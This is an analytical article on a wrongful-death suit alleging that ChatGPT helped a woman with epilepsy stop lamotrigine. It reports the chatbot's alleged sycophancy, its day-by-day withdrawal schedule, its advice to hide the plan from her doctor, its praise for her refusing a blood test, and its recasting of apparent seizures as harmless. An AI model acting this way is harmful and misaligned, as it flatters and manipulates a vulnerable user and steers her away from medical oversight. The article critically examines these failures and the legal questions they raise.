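The result is a weaker guide to how much protection she had left. Drug levels can change after death, and about two days passed before anyone found her. The usual therapeutic range is also approximate, since some patients do fine at levels below it and others have seizures at levels well above it. Studies comparing drug levels in SUDEP with those in other deaths among people with epilepsy haven't consistently found a difference, so a low reading alone doesn't identify the cause of death. Wan's own level on her full dose would be a better comparison, if UW Medicine measured it while lamotrigine was keeping her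 seizures down.

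## How these pressures entered the conversations about stopping the drug

In January 2026 Wan asked ChatGPT to help her take less lamotrigine so that she would speak better in job interviews. By 10 February she was taking none. In between, she told the chatbot about most of her worries, including the green card, her distrust of doctors and the seizures that seemed to be coming back. It sometimes told her to see a doctor, but many of its answers made it easier for her to carry on alone.

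### From a request to a plan

ChatGPT accepted Wan's reason for wanting less of the drug. According to 凤凰网, it approved of the idea and, as she kept asking, drew up new schedules and forecast how her speech would improve. These forecasts had no basis, because nobody had established that lamotrigine was causing the problem, and even a neurologist couldn't have said when her speech would get better. But they gave Wan a date by which she might speak fluently again, which she badly wanted.

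At first the chatbot also told her to consult a doctor. Over several hours, that advice gave way to praise for how she was managing her own medicine, though her epilepsy hadn't changed. A language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far. By then, the conversation contained hours of Wan's arguments for a lower dose and ChatGPT's agreement with them, so more agreement was the most likely continuation. Nobody has tested this explanation on her logs, but it fits OpenAI's concern that its safeguards work less well in long conversations.

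When she said that she distrusted doctors, ChatGPT replied that their advice often aimed to avoid risk and might not fully consider what was best for her. In this case, the main risk her doctors were trying to avoid was to her, although doctors are sometimes too cautious and hers may have paid too little attention to her speech.

Cara reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT eventually wrote a 25-day schedule for coming off lamotrigine completely. Wan had first asked about a much smaller reduction. Her parents blame ChatGPT for the change to complete withdrawal, but neither Cara nor 凤凰网 makes clear who first proposed it. The answer should be in the logs. If Wan asked for a partial reduction and ChatGPT offered complete withdrawal, the most dangerous part of the plan came from ChatGPT. If she kept pressing for a larger reduction, her parents would have to argue that ChatGPT should have refused.

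The plan was to end on 12 February, one day after Wan's employment at Amazon ended, so it probably began around 19 January. If Wan believed that she needed a new job by mid-February, as the press accounts suggest, the plan made little sense even on its own terms. She would have had to interview while her brain was adjusting to smaller and smaller doses, and she would have reached the promised clarity just as her time ran out. The plan fitted an April deadline somewhat better. An adviser who understood her situation would have asked when the interviews were, but the published accounts don't show that ChatGPT did.

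She also asked how her dose would look at the medical exam for a green card. This worry was largely misplaced. Epilepsy doesn't disqualify an applicant, and a lower dose wouldn't have removed the diagnosis from her records. Frequent seizures would probably have made a worse impression than 400 milligrams of a common medicine. She apparently hadn't filed her application, so she had little to gain from changing her dose quickly. A correct answer could have removed one of her reasons for rushing.

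### The appointment on 29 January

Wan saw her primary-care doctor on 29 January, about ten days into the plan. According to the complaint, as Cara reports it, ChatGPT told her before the appointment not to mention the "Lam reduction plan". At or after the visit she declined a blood test that would have shown her lamotrigine level falling, and ChatGPT praised her for a "very robust avoidance strategy".

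Her wish to keep quiet is understandable. A doctor who learned of the plan would very likely have told her to return to her full dose and might have called Poolos, her neurologist. She would then have gone into her interviews with the slowness she was trying to escape.

ChatGPT's part in the secrecy seems to have grown since the antidepressant episode, when Wan suggested not telling the doctor and the chatbot approved. In January, according to the complaint, it directly told her not to mention the plan at her appointment. She may have asked whether she should, but it would still have been a bad answer. The appointment, about two weeks before her death, was a doctor's last known chance to find out what she was doing.

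Wan's parents can cite the episode to argue that ChatGPT steered her away from her doctor, the person best placed to stop her. OpenAI can respond that Wan knew what her doctor would say and deliberately avoided hearing it.

### How ChatGPT explained her symptoms

As the dose fell, Wan described one symptom after another and asked what they meant. The first three rows of the table are based on 凤凰网, and the last is based on Cara's account of the transcripts and complaint. The third column lists possible explanations a neurologist would ordinarily consider, though nobody can now diagnose these episodes with certainty.

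| What she described | ChatGPT's explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble understanding what she read | Her brain was switching from control by the drug to regulating itself | Seizure activity or its after-effects |
| Working on the sofa, then finding herself in bed with no idea what had happened in between | A "low-power mode" before sleep | A seizure with loss of awareness, like some she had had before |
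| Another strange sensation | Without the drug, she was starting to think about time, death and identity | The start of a seizure, which can bring on odd feelings or thoughts |
| Fatigue, trouble speaking and possible seizures | Withdrawal, after which the brain usually recovers | Seizures returning because she had lost the drug's protection |

Withdrawal could have explained her symptoms, since people coming off a drug that acts on the brain can feel tired and unwell for a while. But withdrawal is dangerous for someone with epilepsy, mainly because it can cause seizures, so calling her symptoms withdrawal was no reason to relax.

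The explanations also made it almost impossible for Wan to discover that the plan was failing, because better speech would mean the plan was working and worse speech would mean her brain was recovering. She had started in order to speak more easily, and speaking had become harder, which by her own measure was a good reason to stop.

During the call with her father in early February, she had what sounds like a seizure. In ИноСМИ's translation, Qun Wan waits anxiously and calls to her through more than two minutes of silence, thinking that the episode is lasting longer than her earlier ones. When she came round, they agreed to talk again after she had slept.

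She had told her father that she was cutting her dose by a quarter. By then she was already following a daily plan to reduce it to zero, and had very probably gone well below three-quarters of her usual dose. So her father, the only person known to be urging her to listen to her doctors, was arguing against a much smaller cut than the one she was making.

The next day she told ChatGPT about the call and wondered whether she was doing the right thing. "Maybe it's not such a serious problem?" she wrote, in a translation from the Russian. ChatGPT replied that she didn't need to worry so much about her health. Her question was hopeful, and a sycophantic model tends to give people the answer they seem to hope for. A nurse on a telephone advice line would have sent her for urgent care after hearing that a patient with severe epilepsy had cut her medicine and then been unable to respond for over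 two minutes.

After stopping the drug, she asked whether she should go back on it and come off it more slowly. According to 凤凰网, ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day and to keep going even if she felt unwell, spoke slowly and slept badly. Harrison Dupré quotes it in English as telling her, "You must persevere." Around 10 February it assured her that in most cases the brain would recover to be "clearer, lighter, [and] more emotionally stable" than before the medication. She last wrote to it the following night.

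### At least 158 worries

The Times counted at least 158 times that Wan expressed worry about reducing her epilepsy drug. If these all fell between the start of January and her last message, she did so nearly four times a day on average. ChatGPT sometimes told her to consult a medical professional or trust her doctors. But in many of the conversations about dangerous symptoms, it gave no such advice and repeatedly told her not to worry.

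Wan noticed the symptoms, suspected that they mattered and several times came close to the right conclusion. She raised the same doubt too often for "blind trust" to be a good description of her state of mind. But she took her doubts about ChatGPT's plan mainly to ChatGPT. That is also a form of reliance, and perhaps a more dangerous one, because she could feel that she was checking the plan when she was only asking the chatbot that wrote it.

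Reassurance can also prompt more of this kind of questioning. Psychologists who treat health anxiety find that reassurance often brings brief relief before the doubt returns and the person asks again. That may have happened here, though Wan's worries, unlike most health anxiety, were well founded.

The total would mean more with a breakdown of the replies. If ChatGPT had sent her to a doctor on 120 of the 158 occasions, OpenAI could fairly say that she had ignored clear advice. If it had done so on only 20, and never on a day when she described a seizure, the advice would count for little. The published accounts report only that it "sometimes" did so. Even a high count could mislead, because one "stay at zero" from the source she trusted most could outweigh a dozen earlier suggestions that she call the clinic.

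### What the replies added

Wan's circumstances largely explain what she wanted. She disliked what epilepsy drugs did to her mind and had given up two of them before ChatGPT existed. After the layoff she had reason to hurry, and with interviews to do, she had reason to care about her speech above everything else. She hid the plan because she expected her doctors to forbid it. None of this required a chatbot, and she might well have cut her dose in January without one.

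Without ChatGPT, Wan would have found it harder to stop the drug in this way. ChatGPT gave her a day-by-day plan, which can make a risky decision feel like a medical procedure. It also gave her a justification for secrecy by saying that doctors protect themselves from risk.

ChatGPT's explanations of her symptoms probably did the most damage. Wan had lived with seizures for about 20 years and knew what it was like to lose a stretch of time. Without the explanation about a low-power mode, she would have been more likely to recognize the episode on the sofa as a seizure and go back to her tablets or call someone. She had returned to treatment after stopping at 17, and in 2021 she had told a doctor what she had done. When she asked ChatGPT in 2026 whether to turn back, it told her to keep going.

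This comparison is limited because she had never before faced losing her job and her right to stay in the country at once, and she might have persisted this time whatever anyone told her. But her questions in the last days suggest she was at least open to turning back.

### OpenAI's published rules

Her parents argue that OpenAI should have set a limit on medical advice as firm as its limit on copyrighted text. They are referring to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. The Model Spec ranks its rules by who may override them. Users and businesses building on the model cannot override the strictest rules, but OpenAI lets people change others, which are defaults.

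The document broadly supports the contrast. OpenAI places the rule on respecting creators' rights, which covers requests for the full text of protected works, among the strict limits. It ranks the rule on legal, medical and financial matters lower, under which the model should offer useful information but not advice that requires a licensed professional. OpenAI has revised the document several times, so the parents will have to rely on the edition in force in January 2026. They will also have to show that this edition let ordinary users lift the medical limit, because their argument would be weaker if only businesses could.

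The ranking may matter less than they suggest, because ChatGPT seems to have broken the existing rule. A personal schedule for stopping a prescribed drug is hard to describe as general information. OpenAI also tells its models in the Model Spec not to be sycophantic, and GPT-4o often was. The Model Spec describes the behavior OpenAI wants, but the company has to train a model to follow it. A stricter rule would have helped Wan only if training or a separate filter had enforced it.

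The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, had already drawn a similar contrast. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say in their complaint that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Their version is stronger in one way, because it concerns what the software does, regardless of the written rules.

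Copyrighted text is easier to police, however. A filter can compare a reply with a known song or book, but it takes judgment to decide when an explanation of side effects has become medical advice. A ban on everything medical would also have taken away the help with insurance and appointments that Wan used for years. The parents would have a better argument for a narrower rule, under which ChatGPT would refuse to write a schedule for stopping a prescribed anti-seizure drug unless the prescriber had already agreed to it. Such requests would be fairly easy to recognize, and the rule would rarely block innocent questions.

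### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called Wan's death heartbreaking and said it involved a discontinued version of ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网's summary, he said newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs urgent attention, asking for missing background and giving clear next steps. He added that OpenAI evaluates harmful answers and works with clinicians to test its models, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

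These are the right things to improve. If the model had asked for missing background, Wan might have said when her interviews were and whether Poolos knew about the plan. But the statement doesn't address what GPT-4o told Wan, and OpenAI was still selling that version when she died. On 29 January, the day of her appointment, OpenAI announced it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, mainly because few people still chose it. So OpenAI did not remove it in response to her death or, by its own account, because it was unsafe.

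By January GPT-4o was no longer the default. OpenAI had replaced it in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after many of them complained. OpenAI can say that Wan chose an older model when a better one was available in the same app. Her parents can answer that the company kept selling the model after finding in its own tests that a newer one handled some sensitive conversations better. But those tests didn't cover advice on stopping medicines, so they are only indirect evidence that GPT-4o was worse at it.

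Pusateri's list of improvements could help the parents in court. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the bar doesn't apply to strict product liability, under which a company is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. If the judge treats ChatGPT as a product, the parents could cite the newer models as evidence that a safer design was possible.

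### Causation and shared fault

In California, the parents must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in Wan's death. It doesn't have to be the main cause, but it has to be more than remote or trivial. It normally doesn't qualify if she would have died in the same way without it.

The parents have to connect ChatGPT's replies to the stopping of the drug, and the stopping of the drug to the death. Law360 reports their allegation that lamotrigine was keeping her alive, and the medical studies make the second connection more likely than not. But if jurors thought each connection was 75% likely, and the two were independent, the chance that both were true would be only about 56%. At 70% each, it would be just below half. Juries don't usually calculate like this, but defense lawyers can make the same point without numbers.

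OpenAI will probably concentrate on the first step, since Wan had stopped epilepsy drugs twice without a chatbot. The parents' best response may rest more on the last days of her life than on January. She was asking then whether to resume her medicine, so she had not firmly decided against it, and a different reply could well have changed what she did. That reply would have needed to send her to a doctor or a hospital, because a patient who has been off lamotrigine for several days can't always safely restart at a full dose.

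Her own choices don't automatically defeat the claim, because acting on a product's advice usually doesn't break the chain of causation if the company could have foreseen it. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that her use was unforeseeable. In January 2026, the month she asked about lamotrigine, it launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, and said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also said the feature wasn't meant for diagnosis or treatment, and its terms of use told people not to rely on ChatGPT in place of professional advice.

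Wan's choices could reduce what her parents recover. The California Supreme Court adopted proportional fault in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975) and extended it to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and in a death case the dead person's share reduces the family's award. If jurors valued the parents' loss at $1 million and assigned Wan 40% of the fault, her parents would receive $600,000. They could recover something even if jurors assigned her most of the fault.

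OpenAI could base such an argument on the hidden plan, the refused blood test and her father's plea that she listen to her doctors. The parents could reply that ChatGPT encouraged the secrecy, so OpenAI shouldn't benefit from it. They could also argue that her judgment was impaired. California jurors compare a person with a physical disability to a reasonably careful person with the same disability, and seizures can leave people confused for hours. The impairment argument is stronger for her decisions in February than for her original request, which she seems to have made with a clear head.

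The law treats Wan's vulnerability differently from her choices. A defendant who harms an unusually fragile person is responsible for the full harm, even if a healthier person would have escaped it. OpenAI therefore can't argue for lower damages just because Wan had severe epilepsy. It can still argue that the epilepsy would have killed her anyway, which is a question of causation.

Knowing about a person's weakness also affects how much care someone has to take. Over three years, Wan had told ChatGPT about her epilepsy, her drugs and her fears. OpenAI can say, probably truthfully, that no employee knew any of this, but it designed ChatGPT to keep such details and use them in its replies. The parents therefore have a good argument that OpenAI should also have designed it to be careful with them. A California law, AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, prevents a company that developed an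 AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and argue that the user shared the fault.

It is not certain which state's law will apply, because Wan lived and died in Washington. Washington, like California, divides damages in proportion to fault, so the choice may not matter much on that point. It could matter more for the claim about practicing medicine without a license, which relies on California's licensing rules. Plaintiffs in an earlier suit similarly claimed that OpenAI was in effect offering psychotherapy without a license. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called the product liability theories in that and several similar cases "untested".

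### The Nelson and Raine suits

The family of Samuel Nelson, who died on 31 May 2025 at age 19, is making the closest comparable claim. PPC Land's *parents sue openai after chatgpt drug advice killed their son* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges that GPT-4o gave him personalized drug combinations that killed him, and that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to keep people using it. In a statement published by the Tech Justice Law Project, Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center said that a licensed doctor who gave such advice would face severe legal consequences.

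That comparison fits Wan's case better. Doctors write tapers, so ChatGPT was doing part of a neurologist's job when it wrote hers. It is harder to think of a licensed professional who advises a student on mixing substances. But Wan already had a neurologist, so OpenAI can say that she had access to proper advice and chose not to use it.

In its statement on Nelson, which Bloomberg Law quotes, OpenAI also called the situation heartbreaking and said the exchanges took place on an earlier version that was no longer available and that ChatGPT was no substitute for medical or mental health care. The two statements are so similar that they look like the company's standard response, and they give little idea of how it will defend either case.

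OpenAI's defense in the Raine case is more informative. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had shown signs of serious risk for years before using ChatGPT and had broken the company's terms by getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

OpenAI could adapt most of this to Wan. It could count the times ChatGPT told her to see a doctor, and point to the drugs she had stopped before 2023. The misuse argument would be much weaker because, as far as the published accounts show, she didn't disguise her questions or trick the chatbot into answering them. She told it that she had epilepsy, named the drug and explained why she wanted less of it. But she was an adult, so her parents can't rely on the special care that companies owe to children,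 and jurors may expect more of her than of a 16-year-old boy.

The Raine suit may matter most because it warned OpenAI in August 2025, about five months before Wan asked about lamotrigine. It described a user's long, private conversations with GPT-4o, which sometimes pointed him toward help and at other times, his parents alleged, encouraged him. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published the safeguards it hoped to improve. The company will have to explain why the same model could still tell Wan, who has epilepsy, to stay off her medicine the following January.
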